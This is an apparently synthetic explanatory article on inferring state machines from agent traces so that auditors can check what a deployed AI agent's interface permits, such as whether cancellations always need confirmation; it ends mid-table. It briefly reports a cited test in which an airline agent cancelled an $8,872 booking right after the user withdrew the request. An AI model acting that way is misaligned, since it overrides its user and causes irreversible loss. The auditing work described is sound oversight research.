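# Inferring a state machine from interaction traces to find out what a deployed AI agent's interface can and cannot do

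## What is inferred, and why an auditor would want it

A state machine is a model of a system with a finite set of states, in which each input produces an output and moves the system to its next state. Engineers draw state machines when they design lifts, card readers and network protocols. Someone who has never seen a system's design can also infer a state machine by giving the system inputs, recording the outputs, and working out a state machine that explains the record. Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s. In 2026 several research groups applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks for someone by calling software tools.

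### Buttons, traces and hidden state

Most people have inferred a state machine without calling it that. Someone using an unfamiliar microwave oven presses Start, and nothing happens. They set one minute and press Start again, and the oven runs. They press Start a third time and, on many ovens, this adds thirty seconds. The same button has had three effects, so the oven must have at least three states. After some more presses, the person has a usable mental diagram, with arrows from "no time set" to "ready" to "running" and back.

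Written out in full, the diagram consists of a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, a list of inputs, a list of outputs, and two rules. For every pair of a state and an input, one rule gives the output and the other gives the next state. Textbooks call this a Mealy machine. (In a close relative, the Moore machine, the output depends on the state alone.)

The outsider works from a set of traces, each of which records the sequence of inputs and outputs in one session. Between sessions the outsider performs a reset, which returns the system to its starting state. For the oven, this means pressing Stop until the clock comes back, and for a chat agent it usually means opening a new session. Without resets, nobody can tell whether two traces differ because the inputs differed or because the sessions started in different states. A clean reset can be hard to get. Opening a new chat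 session does not restore a flight that was cancelled in an earlier one, and *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,570 recordings of people using 50 apps, notes that exploratory actions in a real app can change data on a remote server or commit a transaction.

Hidden state is anything inside a system that changes how it responds to an input but does not show on the screen or in the reply. An oven with a child lock but no lock symbol has hidden state, because its display shows the same clock whether or not Start will work. Givens, Chakarov and colleagues, in *Exploring the Internal State of User Interfaces*, found a more worrying case. They built a mock-up of a commercial insulin pump, had a program press its keys and capture the display, and inferred a state machine from the recordings. Two of the machine's states showed the same screen, "Enter BG", which prompts the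 patient for a blood glucose reading. The B key led to a screen for choosing the type of manual dose in one of those states and had no effect in the other.

Different states can show the same screen, so an observer has to tell states apart by how the system responds to later inputs. Two input histories lead to the same state exactly when every possible sequence of further inputs produces the same outputs after both. There are infinitely many such sequences and a record contains only finitely many, so every inferred machine includes some guesses about which histories lead to the same state.

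### From sealed boxes to deployed agents

Edward F. Moore posed the problem in 1956, in a paper of thought experiments where the experimenter can feed inputs to a sealed machine and read its outputs but cannot open it. Moore gave a procedure for identifying the machine and proved that the work grows exponentially in the worst case, because a state may be reachable only through one exact sequence of inputs, as in a combination lock. Dana Angluin's 1987 learning algorithm made the task far more practical, and researchers later inferred state machines for bank cards and internet security protocols. *User interface model discovery* (Gimblett and Thimbleby, 2010) applied the idea to user interfaces by simulating a user's actions to explore a system's states. Other software can then search the resulting model for usability problems. The 2013 insulin-pump study was inspired by that work and added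 computer vision, so it needed no access to the interface's code.

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is everything in the agent except the model. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for people who build agents, describes the bare model as text in and text out, with no memory between calls and no loop. The model can output a request to use a tool, but the harness has to carry it out. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), based on the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, divides the harness into seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between calling the model and executing its actions, the connection to the model's provider, the tools, the memory, the safety controls and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and the means by which users add extensions.

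In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a deployed agent as the model combined with its prompts, policies, tools and guardrails. They warn that a change to any of these can silently break a workflow in the next release.

How much the harness matters depends on what one measures. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same language model and by 16.8 points across twelve language models in the same harness. On that evidence, the model matters more than the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) adds that a model that does well in one harness can do much worse in another. Both comparisons mainly concern task success, but an auditor often cares about other behavior, such as whether the agent stops and asks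 before it acts. Harnesses clearly differ in this respect, as their code shows. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines whose only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Its reported results on a bug-fixing benchmark fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the language models differ. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Two agents with similar scores can therefore behave quite differently when they are about to do something irreversible.

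The harness is also likely to contain hidden state. It controls what the language model receives from earlier in the session, which approvals are still valid and which credentials are active, and a user sees none of this in the chat window. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, concludes that evaluating a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent. The report also distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts.

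### Application, interface and habits

A state machine inferred from an agent's traces can describe any of three things, and it is easy to present a state machine of one as evidence about another.

The first is the application that the agent operates. Its inputs are taps and clicks, and its outputs are screens. A state machine of the application shows what pressing a control would do in the current state, which is useful for building a safe replica for training or testing an agent. Wang and colleagues give an example from Meituan, a Chinese services app, where the first tap on "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting unchanged. For comparison, they built a replica in the style of PhoneWorld, a concurrent project, and it switched the setting off on the first tap. The replica still passed a check of the setting's final value, because the setting is off in both versions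 once the workflow is complete.

An auditor more often needs a state machine of the interface that the agent offers its users, where the inputs are the user's messages and the outputs are the agent's visible replies. The auditor can use it to find out whether a user can reach a given outcome without passing a given check. Lin and colleagues' tester, AgentEval, works only through this interface. It can open a fresh session or send a message and receive the reply, but it cannot see prompts, tool calls or databases. In one session with an airline agent from a public test suite, the tester asked to cancel a reservation. The agent said the booking was eligible, asked whether to go ahead, and reported the cancellation only after a "yes". But the agent did not always ask first. In another test, the tester asked to cancel a business-class round trip worth $8,872 and withdrew the request in the next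 message, and the agent cancelled the booking at once.

A state machine can also describe the agent's own behaviour, including which tool it tends to call after which, where it branches, and where it loops. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATLAS* that researchers had modelled the agent's environment but neglected explicit models of the agent's behaviour. Their models attach a probability to each move, which helps answer questions such as what the agent usually does next and which paths end in failure. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built machines of this kind from twelve public datasets. The machines had between 7 and 43 states each, and the researchers propose using them for safety auditing and for monitoring agents while they run.

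Cho and colleagues built a single machine from the traces of four language models in a customer-service test suite, and it could replay every step of all four. They take this as evidence that, within such suites, the harness shapes the pattern of actions more than the language model does. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because their method gives each kind of action one state and keeps nearly every pair of consecutive actions found anywhere in the pooled traces. The machine would therefore replay four models that behaved differently almost as well as four that behaved alike. A sharper test would be to build the machine from one language model's traces and replay another's.

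If an airline's website shows a confirmation box before every cancellation, a machine of the website will contain the box, but the agent may click through it without consulting the customer. A machine of the agent's behavior might show a strong habit, such as looking up the fare rules before cancelling in all 500 recorded runs, but not whether a customer could talk the agent out of the lookup. Only a machine of the interface describes what users can and cannot bring about, and the other two are supporting evidence for that purpose.

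Auditors have a practical reason to build such a machine themselves, because developers publish little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and agent-specific safety evaluations for four of the 30 agents. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and four sent substantive comments. Outside observation can fill part of that gap, and a state machine lets auditors use their observations to answer general questions. For example, transcripts show that confirmations happened, but a short search of a machine with a few dozen transitions can establish whether any route leads to a cancellation without one, provided the machine is accurate.

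### A booking assistant with a hidden rule

A small invented example illustrates the difficulty. A booking assistant takes three inputs: r (request cancellation), y (yes) and n (withdraw). After a few minutes of use, it appears to have two states, Idle and Pending. Each cell below gives the output and then the next state.

| State | r | y | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | asks for confirmation → Pending | nothing → Idle | nothing → Idle |
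| Pending | asks for confirmation → Pending | cancels the booking → Idle | withdraws the request → Idle |

In this machine, every cancellation needs a y after a request for confirmation. In the real system, however, once a session has three completed cancellations, r cancels immediately. Perhaps a developer added a counter to the harness to spare busy customers the repeated question. With this rule, the real system needs seven states, each labelled with the number of cancellations completed so far.

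| State | r | y | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-0 | asks for confirmation → Pending-0 | nothing → Idle-0 | nothing → Idle-0 |
| Pending-0 | asks for confirmation → Pending-0 | cancels the booking → Idle-1 | withdraws the request → Idle-0 |
| Idle-1 | asks for confirmation → Pending-1 | nothing → Idle-1 | nothing → Idle-1 |
| Pending-1 | asks for confirmation → Pending-1 | cancels the booking → Idle-2 | withdraws the request → Idle-1 |
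| Idle-2 | asks for confirmation → Pending-2 | nothing → Idle-2 | nothing → Idle-2 |
| Pending-2 | asks for confirmation → Pending-2 | cancels the booking → Idle-3 | withdraws the request → Idle-2 |
| Idle-3 | **cancels the booking → Idle-3** | nothing → Idle-3 | nothing → Idle-3 |

There is no Pending-3, because from Idle-3 the assistant never waits for an answer. Cancellations after the third don't change its behavior, so they leave the system in Idle-3. A reset returns it to Idle-0.

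The counter is the hidden state. A customer cannot tell Idle-0 from Idle-2 by the replies alone, and the two machines give identical outputs for every session of six inputs or fewer. Of the 2,187 possible sessions of seven inputs, only r, y, r, y, r, y, r gets different outputs from the two machines. Customers who cancel one or two bookings will never produce that session, but a travel agent calling off a group trip will produce it on the fourth booking. An auditor with ten thousand ordinary sessions on file could infer the two-state machine, find that it explains every one of them, and wrongly report that the assistant never cancels without a yes.

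A machine is faithful when it agrees with the real system on the behaviour in question, including on sequences that nobody recorded. This is a much stronger property than agreement with the recorded traces. The central question about an inferred machine is whether it stays faithful when the system enters states that the traces never reached, as with the booking assistant's counter, or changes in ways that they never covered. For example, the operator may rewrite the prompt or swap the language model next week, and a machine that was right in every detail can then become wrong.

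Something like the unvisited state occurred in the insulin-pump study. Givens and colleagues always looked for the smallest machine consistent with their recordings. From 400 interactions with the mock-up, they obtained a machine with 13 states that fitted all 400 perfectly, but from 1,000 interactions they obtained one with 15.

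## Deciding what counts as an input, an output and a state

The inputs to the booking assistant in the example above were already sorted into r, y and n. In a real transcript the customer writes something like "hi, can you get rid of my Thursday flight", and someone has to decide that this counts as r. An abstraction is the rule that turns raw clicks, screens and sentences into a short list of symbols, called the model's alphabet. An auditor has to settle the abstraction before inferring anything. The learning algorithm receives only the symbols, so if the abstraction drops a distinction, collecting more traces will not recover it.

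A small alphabet also keeps the work feasible. Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues reported in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2012) that the learning program LearnLib slowed down severely beyond 20 inputs. In one of their examples, a user registers a name and password and later logs in with them. A rule that compares each name and password with the first and last values of every kind entered so far produces more than 160 inputs, but four are enough: register, log in correctly, log in incorrectly and log out.

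### Two ways to lose the confirmation step

Suppose the auditor of the booking assistant treats every wording as a separate symbol. Customers rarely phrase a request in exactly the same words, and an agent built on a language model also varies its replies. With five phrasings for each reply, a four-turn session can produce 625 different sequences of replies, even if the customer's wording stays the same. The observation tree merges traces where they begin the same way, so it will have almost nothing to merge. If no input symbol occurs twice, a single-state machine that simply lists each message with the reply it got fits the whole record, and a program that searches for the smallest consistent machine will return that list.

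If the auditor logs both "asks for confirmation" and "cancels the booking" as "reply", the simple machine keeps its two states, because y still gets a reply in Pending and nothing in Idle. But no transition is labelled as a cancellation any more, so the auditor cannot use the machine to find out whether a cancellation needs a yes. The hidden counter is also harder to find. The seven-input session no longer exposes it, because the question and the cancellation are now both "reply", and the difference appears only after an eighth input, y or n. If the auditor labels every output "reply", even when nothing happens, the machine shrinks to one state whatever the assistant does.

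Either mistake can therefore produce a one-state machine that fits the record perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the abstraction was right.

Labelling the outputs does not determine what the states are. The quickest way to get a diagram is to make every label a state, as Cho and colleagues did with kinds of action, but that works only if there is no hidden state. On the insulin pump, it would merge the two states that show "Enter BG". It is safer to treat labels as outputs and use the learning algorithm to infer how many states share each label.

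### Labelling screens and tool calls

For graphical applications, the abstraction that takes the least work is a hash, a short code computed from the screen image. The auditor can hash only part of the screen, leaving out the clock and the advertisements. An ordinary hash changes when a single pixel does, so many tools use a perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar codes.

However, grouping screens by how similar they look is often a mistake. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied three abstractions to the same recordings of three phone apps and three websites. For the Maps app, image hashing gave 12 states, merging screens that a vision-language model judged similar gave 63, and labelling screens by their function in the task also gave 12. The two 12-state graphs were quite different. Under hashing, actions grouped together were no more alike than actions kept apart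 (similarity scores of 42.1 and 42.7). Under functional labels, the scores were 60.3 and 38.4.

That comparison somewhat favours the functional labels, because the labeller saw the action and the goal as well as the screen, so some of the likeness came from the labelling itself. Despite this advantage, another method separated the actions better on two of the six applications. An auditor also can't use this labelling method unchanged, because a state machine meant to predict what an action will do can't use that action to decide which state the system is in.

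Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, combine image comparison with a language model. Their program first compares two screens by perceptual hash, structural similarity and the share of changed pixels, and merges them if all three measures clearly indicate a match. It sends ambiguous pairs to a language model, with instructions to ignore differences in fonts, window borders and timestamps but not those in data, error messages and available controls. In a synthetic test with one software extension, a model built from three recordings correctly sorted the other 25 into passing and failing runs, but the test did not score the screen matching separately. Comparing images first is risky for an audit because a payment setting that flips from "on" to "off" changes very few pixels, so a lenient threshold could merge the two screens before the language model compares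 them. Ignoring timestamps can also hide a real difference, for instance if free cancellation ends at midnight.

Tool calls are easier to label because they come with names. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes two ways of labelling an agent's steps. One applies fixed rules to the type of tool, the error code and whether the call is a retry. The other uses a program that converts the agent's written reasoning into numbers. In both cases, a clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and a score for how compact and well separated the groups are determines how many to keep. The advantage of fixed rules is that two auditors will extract the same features from the same log. But tool names alone leave out the arguments, so cancelling the booking that the customer named looks the same as cancelling someone else's. The compactness score doesn't help, because it ignores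 which differences matter to the audit. An outsider with access only to the chat window also has no tool log to label.

### Mappers that remember the session

Sometimes the right label for an input depends on what happened earlier. In *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata*, Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager describe a system where a user can log in, change the password and log out. A password that was correct before the change is wrong after it. If the abstraction ignores the password, "log in" sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails for no visible reason.

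Their solution is a mapper, a small program between the learner and the system. It translates each abstract input into a concrete one, sends it, and translates the answer back. The action and the mapper's current state together determine which label the action gets. In the password example, the mapper stores the current password and whether the user is logged in. A login attempt becomes "login, correct" if the password matches the stored one and "login, wrong" if it doesn't. When a logged-in user sets a new password, the mapper stores that instead.

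For the booking assistant, a mapper could store which booking the customer named and label each cancellation as "named booking" or "other booking". A cancellation of the wrong booking would then appear in the model as a separate output. However, the mapper would now hold part of the system's state. A reviewer who receives only the diagram cannot know what "named" meant, so an auditor who submits such a model as evidence should include the mapper.

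Many mappers also permanently discard information, for example by labelling every quoted fare "price". When the auditor translates the abstract model back into concrete outputs, the translated model allows any price where the real system would quote a specific one. Aarts and colleagues proved that if the abstract model covers everything the system does in abstract terms, the translated model covers everything it does in concrete terms. When this condition holds, anything the translated model rules out never happens in the real system. Behaviour it allows may only be a result of the lost detail, so the auditor needs to test it on the real system. The condition is hard to meet because the abstract model must also cover behaviour that nobody recorded.

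Aarts and colleagues also point out, in their paper on history-dependent abstractions, that a test through a mapper can pass even though the model is wrong if the mapper always picks the same concrete action for an abstract one. For example, a tester who always sends "Yes" for the abstract action y will never find out that the agent also takes "hmm, I suppose" as consent.

### When a predictable system looks random

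The password example shows how an abstraction can make a deterministic system, one that always responds the same way to the same inputs, look random. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "conflict" for different outputs observed for the same inputs. The inputs have to match all the way back to the last reset. The microwave's Start button shows no conflict, because different presses came before each of its effects.

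Suppose the airline sells some fares that customers cannot cancel, and the auditor has three sessions on file. In the first, the customer writes "Cancel booking 41", the assistant asks for confirmation, the customer answers "Yes" and the assistant cancels. The second goes the same way, except that the customer writes "Please get rid of 58" and "Go ahead". In the third, the customer writes "Cancel booking 77" and the assistant refuses.

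| Abstraction | Input sequences that occur more than once | Of these, with conflicting outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording is its own symbol | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs r and y; every output is "reply" | 2 | 0 |
| Inputs r and y; outputs "asks", "cancels", "refuses" | 2 | 1 |
| As above, with r split by type of fare | 2 | 0 |

Under the third abstraction, the assistant responds to r with a question in two sessions and a refusal in one. It followed its rule every time, but r covers two situations that the rule treats differently. The fourth abstraction removes this conflict. The first two also have no conflicts, but only because one never repeats an input and the other cannot distinguish between outputs.

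A learner can refine its own abstraction when a test contradicts its model. Tomte, the program that Aarts and colleagues built, starts with the coarsest rule, which ignores all data values, and builds a model using a fresh value each time. It then tests the model with values that sometimes repeat. If a test contradicts the model, either the model is wrong or the abstraction is too coarse. To find out which, Tomte reruns the test with fresh values in place of the repeated ones that its rule ignores. If the abstract outputs stay the same, the model is wrong, and the learner uses the test as a counterexample. If they change, the abstraction is too coarse, because it treats as identical two sequences that the system handles differently. Tomte then replaces values one at a time until it finds the repetition that matters, adds that comparison to its rule and starts learning again.

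The researchers tried this on a protocol for setting up internet calls. In one test, the system accepted a message where the model predicted an error, but the error came back when the test was run with fresh values. The system was checking whether a value in the last message matched one in the opening invitation. Tomte learned eight systems with between zero and nine refinements each, and a separate equivalence checker confirmed all eight models. On the login procedure, it arrived at seven inputs, compared with four for the best handmade rule. But the method handles only systems that test whether values are equal, and the prototype handles only those that remember just the first or last value of each kind. It can't handle a rule like "free cancellation within 24 hours", which involves arithmetic on dates.

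Deployed agents add real randomness, because language models usually sample their replies. The rerun still works as a diagnosis if the auditor repeats it. For the airline, the auditor would send "Cancel booking 41" in 20 fresh sessions and "Cancel booking 77" in 20 more, restoring the bookings each time. If the agent asks for confirmation in all 20 of the first group and refuses in all 20 of the second, the symbol r was too coarse. If both outcomes occur within a group, the cause is instead the sampling, a reset that did not restore everything, or a system that changed in the meantime. Twenty sessions can still miss a behaviour. One that occurs in one session out of ten will be absent from all 20 about 12% of the time.

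The labeller can also introduce randomness. If a language model assigns the labels, the auditor should have it label the same transcript several times before attributing a conflict to the agent.

Tran-Truong and Le offer a statistical check for models in which each label is a state. It compares a model in which the next label depends only on the current one with a model that also uses the label before. They compute −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁), where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two models' log-likelihoods and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative result means that the extra step of history improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for added parameters, so the labels leave out some of the state. In simulations, this check flagged all 15 sets of traces from a process with a two-step memory. A second check, which compared how long runs took to succeed, flagged none of them.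 Neither raised a false alarm on 30 sets from a process with a one-step memory. If the labels fail a check, the remedy is to relabel the steps, divide the traces into groups or use a richer model. Neither check can detect a state that the traces never reached.

### ATLAS: labels from a language model

Rules for labelling long agent transcripts are hard to write in advance, so several groups have a language model do the labelling. Lin and colleagues use one to label the turns of a conversation. In ATLAS, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, the model also creates the categories for both actions and observations before a learning algorithm searches for hidden states.

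The agent they studied carries out penetration tests, which probe a computer's defences with permission. Its task was to gain administrator rights on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. The researchers recorded 20 runs on each machine, with at most 20 turns per run. DeepSeek V4 Flash served as the agent's language model and also did the labelling, which had three stages:

1. The model reads the interactions from all 20 runs in batches and proposes categories. Action categories describe what the agent did and, optionally, to what. Observation categories combine how useful the result was with the part of the system it concerned, such as a discovery about a file.
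2. Different batches produce different names for the same thing, so the model receives the full list and merges categories that mean the same.
3. The model goes through each run again and gives every step one action label and one observation label from the merged list. If its answer has the wrong format, the program asks again.

The last step of each run is also marked as a success or failure. Alergia, a learning algorithm, then arranges the labelled runs in a tree and merges points whose continuations look statistically alike. For each virtual machine, this produces a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on every transition. Each state has a pair of labels, and two states can have the same pair if different things tend to follow them. ATLAS can therefore represent some hidden state, which a diagram with one state per label pair cannot.

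On one virtual machine, the chain showed that after finding the decisive weakness, the agent exploited it immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The chains for two other machines had 57 and 41 states, and the researchers reduced each to seven to make them readable. In the 41-state chain, this merged a step that mattered for success into a group of exploratory steps.

The researchers then used the chains to give smaller language models step-by-step suggestions on the same tasks. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts with these suggestions, compared with one of 60 without them. A model with 8 billion parameters went from three successes to 17. The labels clearly preserved something useful about how to succeed, but an auditor needs an accurate description of the original agent, and a chain can help another agent without providing one.

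The study describes the alphabet as stable but doesn't report repeating the labelling, so it's unclear whether another model, or the same model on another day, would have produced the same chain. It also doesn't report how well a chain predicts runs it wasn't learned from. Because the same language model was both agent and labeller, it may have misread a result while acting and again while labelling, in which case the chain would contain the misreading as fact.

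The sample is also small. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give at most 400 steps, or an average of about seven per state in the 57-state chain. If each run reached the decisive weakness once, the 30% would be six of the 20 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%.

### Checks an auditor can run

The auditor can first have a model from a different developer relabel the traces using the existing categories, which tests whether the labels were assigned consistently. Letting that model invent its own categories also tests the choice of alphabet. Either way, the auditor should infer a second machine from the new labels and compare what the two machines imply, not their state names, because the same state can get different names. When Zhang and colleagues compared automatic graphs with manually corrected ones for three websites, the lists of the most failure-prone states overlapped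 by only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the mismatch came from different names for the same state, and the rankings of states by failures correlated at 0.94.

Their five human annotators agreed on 83.1% of judgements about 71 states. If two labellers had an 83% chance of agreeing on each turn, independently of the other turns, they would agree on every turn of a six-turn session only about a third of the time. Someone should read the transcript where labels differ near an irreversible action.

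The right level of detail depends on the purpose. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) compared six abstractions for testing websites and found that fine ones helped testers that build a model of the site, while compact ones suited testers that use reinforcement learning. An auditor can infer one machine with finer labels and another with coarser labels, then check whether both support the same conclusion. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues wrongly merged or split 10% of their state labels at random, and the worst bottleneck stayed the same in at least 92% of trials.

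That result is less reassuring for an audit than for its original purpose, which was to find where agents fail most often. Scattered labelling errors can leave a ranking of failures largely unchanged, but a single error can make the claim that no cancellation happens without a yes false, for example if the labeller reads "I've gone ahead and cancelled that" as a request for confirmation. Language models may also make the same mistake every time, and random errors don't reproduce that pattern.

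The auditor should list every input sequence that occurs in more than one session, and report how many there are and how many have conflicting outputs. If six of 240 repeated sequences conflict, the auditor should rerun those six first. Finding no conflicts means little if only four sequences were repeated, or if the alphabet uses one label for both asking and cancelling.

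## Inferring a machine from traces already recorded

An auditor often has a log of past sessions but cannot run new ones. Inferring a state machine from such a log is called passive learning. Most methods first merge the traces' shared prefixes into an observation tree, then merge nodes of the tree into states. The tree contains only recorded behavior, so everything the finished machine implies about other sequences comes from merging nodes. Anyone judging the machine therefore needs to know how the method decides which nodes to merge.

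### Merging four traces by hand

Suppose the booking assistant's log contains four sessions, with the turns already labelled:

- r asks, y cancels, r asks, n withdraws
- r asks, n withdraws, y nothing
- r asks, r asks, y cancels
- y nothing, r asks

Three of the sessions start with the same step, which the tree stores only once. The twelve recorded steps therefore become eleven points in the tree, including the starting point.

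| Point | Inputs so far | Recorded next steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | r asks → 1; y nothing → 2 |
| 1 | r | r asks → 3; y cancels → 4; n withdraws → 5 |
| 2 | y | r asks → 6 |
| 3 | r, r | y cancels → 7 |
| 4 | r, y | r asks → 8 |
| 5 | r, n | y nothing → 9 |
| 6 | y, r | none |
| 7 | r, r, y | none |
| 8 | r, y, r | n withdraws → 10 |
| 9 | r, n, y | none |
| 10 | r, y, r, n | none |

Two points may merge unless the same input sequence was recorded after both and produced different outputs. To test a pair, the auditor compares the outputs for every input recorded at both points. If the outputs match, the points those inputs lead to must merge too, because each state in the machine has only one next state for each input. The auditor then compares those points in the same way. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025) call these additional merges "implied merges" in *Extending AALpy with Passive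 Learning*, which adds a general merging program to AALpy, an open-source library for inferring state machines.

Taking the points in order, and trying the earliest state first, gives this result:

1. Points 1 and 0 cannot merge, because y cancels a booking at point 1 and does nothing at point 0. Point 1 becomes a second state, Pending, alongside Idle.
2. Point 2 can merge with point 0. Both answer r with a question, so point 6 joins point 1.
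3. Point 3 conflicts with point 0 on y but can merge with point 1, and point 7 then joins point 4.
4. Point 4 can merge with point 0. Point 8 therefore joins point 1, and since n withdraws the request at both, point 10 joins point 5.
5. Point 5 can merge with point 0, and point 9 goes with it.

The result is the two-state machine from the first section, with one cell blank because nobody in the log withdrew a request when none was pending. The hidden counter disappears at step 4 because nothing in the four sessions distinguishes point 0 from point 4, which are really Idle-0 and Idle-1.

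Some of these merges were also arbitrary, since points 2 and 4 could each have merged with point 1 instead. These options give four different two-state machines that fit the log perfectly. In three of them, a customer can get a booking cancelled without a fresh question, for example by sending "yes" twice at the start of a session. The auditor avoided those three only by trying the earliest state first. Two more sessions, (y, y) and (r, y, y), would have ruled them out.

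One informative trace can show that a machine is wrong without supplying enough evidence to build the right one. If we add the revealing session r, y, r, y, r, y, r, in which the last request cancels a booking at once, merging points 0 and 4 leads to a conflict, which is evidence of the counter. But the same procedure returns a machine with five states, while the real system has seven. In the five-state machine, a second "yes" straight after the first cancellation cancels another booking, which the real assistant never does. No trace contains a "yes" straight after a cancellation, so nothing prevented the bad merge.

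### What each method merges on

The procedure above is RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. Other methods use different rules, so the same four traces can produce a machine with anywhere from one to seven states, depending on the method.

| Method | Rule for merging | States from the four traces |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest consistent machine | A solver finds the fewest states that produce no conflict | 2 |
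| RPNI | Merge with the first state that produces no conflict | 2 |
| EDSM | Make the conflict-free merge with the most evidence first | 2 |
| k-tails, with k = 1 | Merge points with identical recorded next steps | 7 |
| Alergia, with ε = 0.005 | Merge points whose frequencies do not differ significantly | 1 |
| Directly-follows graph | Merge points reached by the same step | 5 |

Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) is meant to improve on RPNI's fixed order. It scores each possible merge by how many pairs of points it would join without a conflict. Once Idle and Pending are separate, merging point 4 with point 0 scores three, counting the two implied merges, and every other candidate scores two or less. EDSM therefore makes this merge first, which erases the counter. Merging point 2 with either Idle or Pending scores two, so the order of the states still determines whether the machine allows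 a cancellation after two bare yeses.

The k-tails method, from 1972, merges two points only if their recorded continuations up to length k are the same. It treats missing data as a difference. Point 5 has a recorded y and point 4 has a recorded r, so k-tails keeps them apart although nothing in the traces contradicts a merge. The inferred machine and the real system both have seven states, but the match is a coincidence. A larger k makes the method stricter and the machine bigger.

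Alergia works on frequencies, which suits agents that respond differently from run to run. Suppose a certain next step followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one point and f₂ of n₂ visits to another. The points are compatible on that step if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

and they merge if they and their continuations pass for every step. A smaller ε leads to more merging. With ε at 0.005, the first factor on the right is about 1.73. Two frequencies can never differ by more than 1, so with equal numbers of visits each point needs at least 12 before even completely opposite behaviour prevents a merge. That is why four traces collapse into one state. At 20 visits each, the threshold is 0.77: an agent that asks for confirmation 95% of the time in one situation and 25% in another would still get a single state for both.

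von Berg and Aichernig observed this effect with a simulated car alarm that sometimes failed to register a closing door. From 200 traces of 10 to 20 steps, the version of Alergia for systems with inputs returned a machine that was one state short. They tried several refinements, including a rule that used knowledge about the car. Even the best of the probabilistic models merged the faulty armed state with the working one, which removed information about how to reproduce the fault.

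The directly-follows graph has one state for each kind of step plus a starting state, and a transition wherever one step directly followed another in some trace. Building it doesn't require comparing continuations. Cho and colleagues used this method on agent traces with an added filter, which drops any transition that occurs exactly once in the whole log unless it is the only way out of its state. When the booking log includes the seven-input session, the immediate cancellation occurs once, directly after an ordinary cancellation. Requests for confirmation also follow ordinary cancellations, so the filter deletes the one recorded case of the assistant cancelling without asking. That may be sensible for summarising typical behaviour, but an auditor should switch the filter off or review everything it removes.

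### Two limits

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that examples of what a system does, without examples of what it does not do, are not enough to identify it in general. Suppose a log lists only sessions that a system permits, and the system either limits cancellations per session to some fixed number or has no limit. A learner that always succeeds must eventually settle on the right limit when there is one. If there is no limit, someone can give the learner sessions with at most one cancellation until it outputs "one", add sessions with two until it outputs "two", and so on. The system permits every one of these sessions, but the learner keeps changing its output and never settles on "no limit".

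How much this matters depends on what the traces contain. In the booking log, each output excludes every other output for the same input, and those exclusions blocked merges. A learner with such a record can eventually infer the correct machine, though it cannot determine when it has. A log of an agent's tool calls usually lacks such exclusions. It may show that the agent looked up the fare rules and then cancelled, but not whether the agent would have refused to cancel without looking them up first.

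Gold's second limit, from 1978, concerns computing time. Finding the smallest machine consistent with a record is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the record's length.

One way to prove this is to turn a timetabling problem into a record. Each exam becomes an input history. For every two exams that share a student, the record contains a continuation that gets different outputs after the two histories, so those histories cannot share a state, just as the exams cannot share a time slot. The smallest machine then has one state per slot plus a starting state, so a method that always found this machine quickly would also find the shortest timetable quickly. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) shows that the problem stays NP-hard when the record is one uninterrupted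 session with only two inputs and two outputs. An auditor who cannot reset a device has only such an uninterrupted session to work from. With several sessions, even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is hard.

Fast methods such as RPNI find the right machine if the record contains a characteristic sample, a set of traces that prevents every wrong merge. The traces this sample must contain depend on the real system, so an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether it contains one. For the booking assistant, the sample would have to include sessions long enough to reach the fourth request.

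### An insulin pump and a calculator

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and smaller records can be manageable. In the insulin-pump study, Givens and colleagues used the Z3 solver to find the smallest consistent machines. Their program gives each point of the observation tree a number, and points with the same number form one state. Two points must get different numbers if they show different screens or if the same inputs lead from them to different screens. The solver looks for a solution that uses as few numbers as possible. They tried the program on the pump mock-up and on the Windows calculator, where they limited the input to the digit 5, the arithmetic operators and the equals key.

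| Interface | Interactions | Resets | Points in the tree | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
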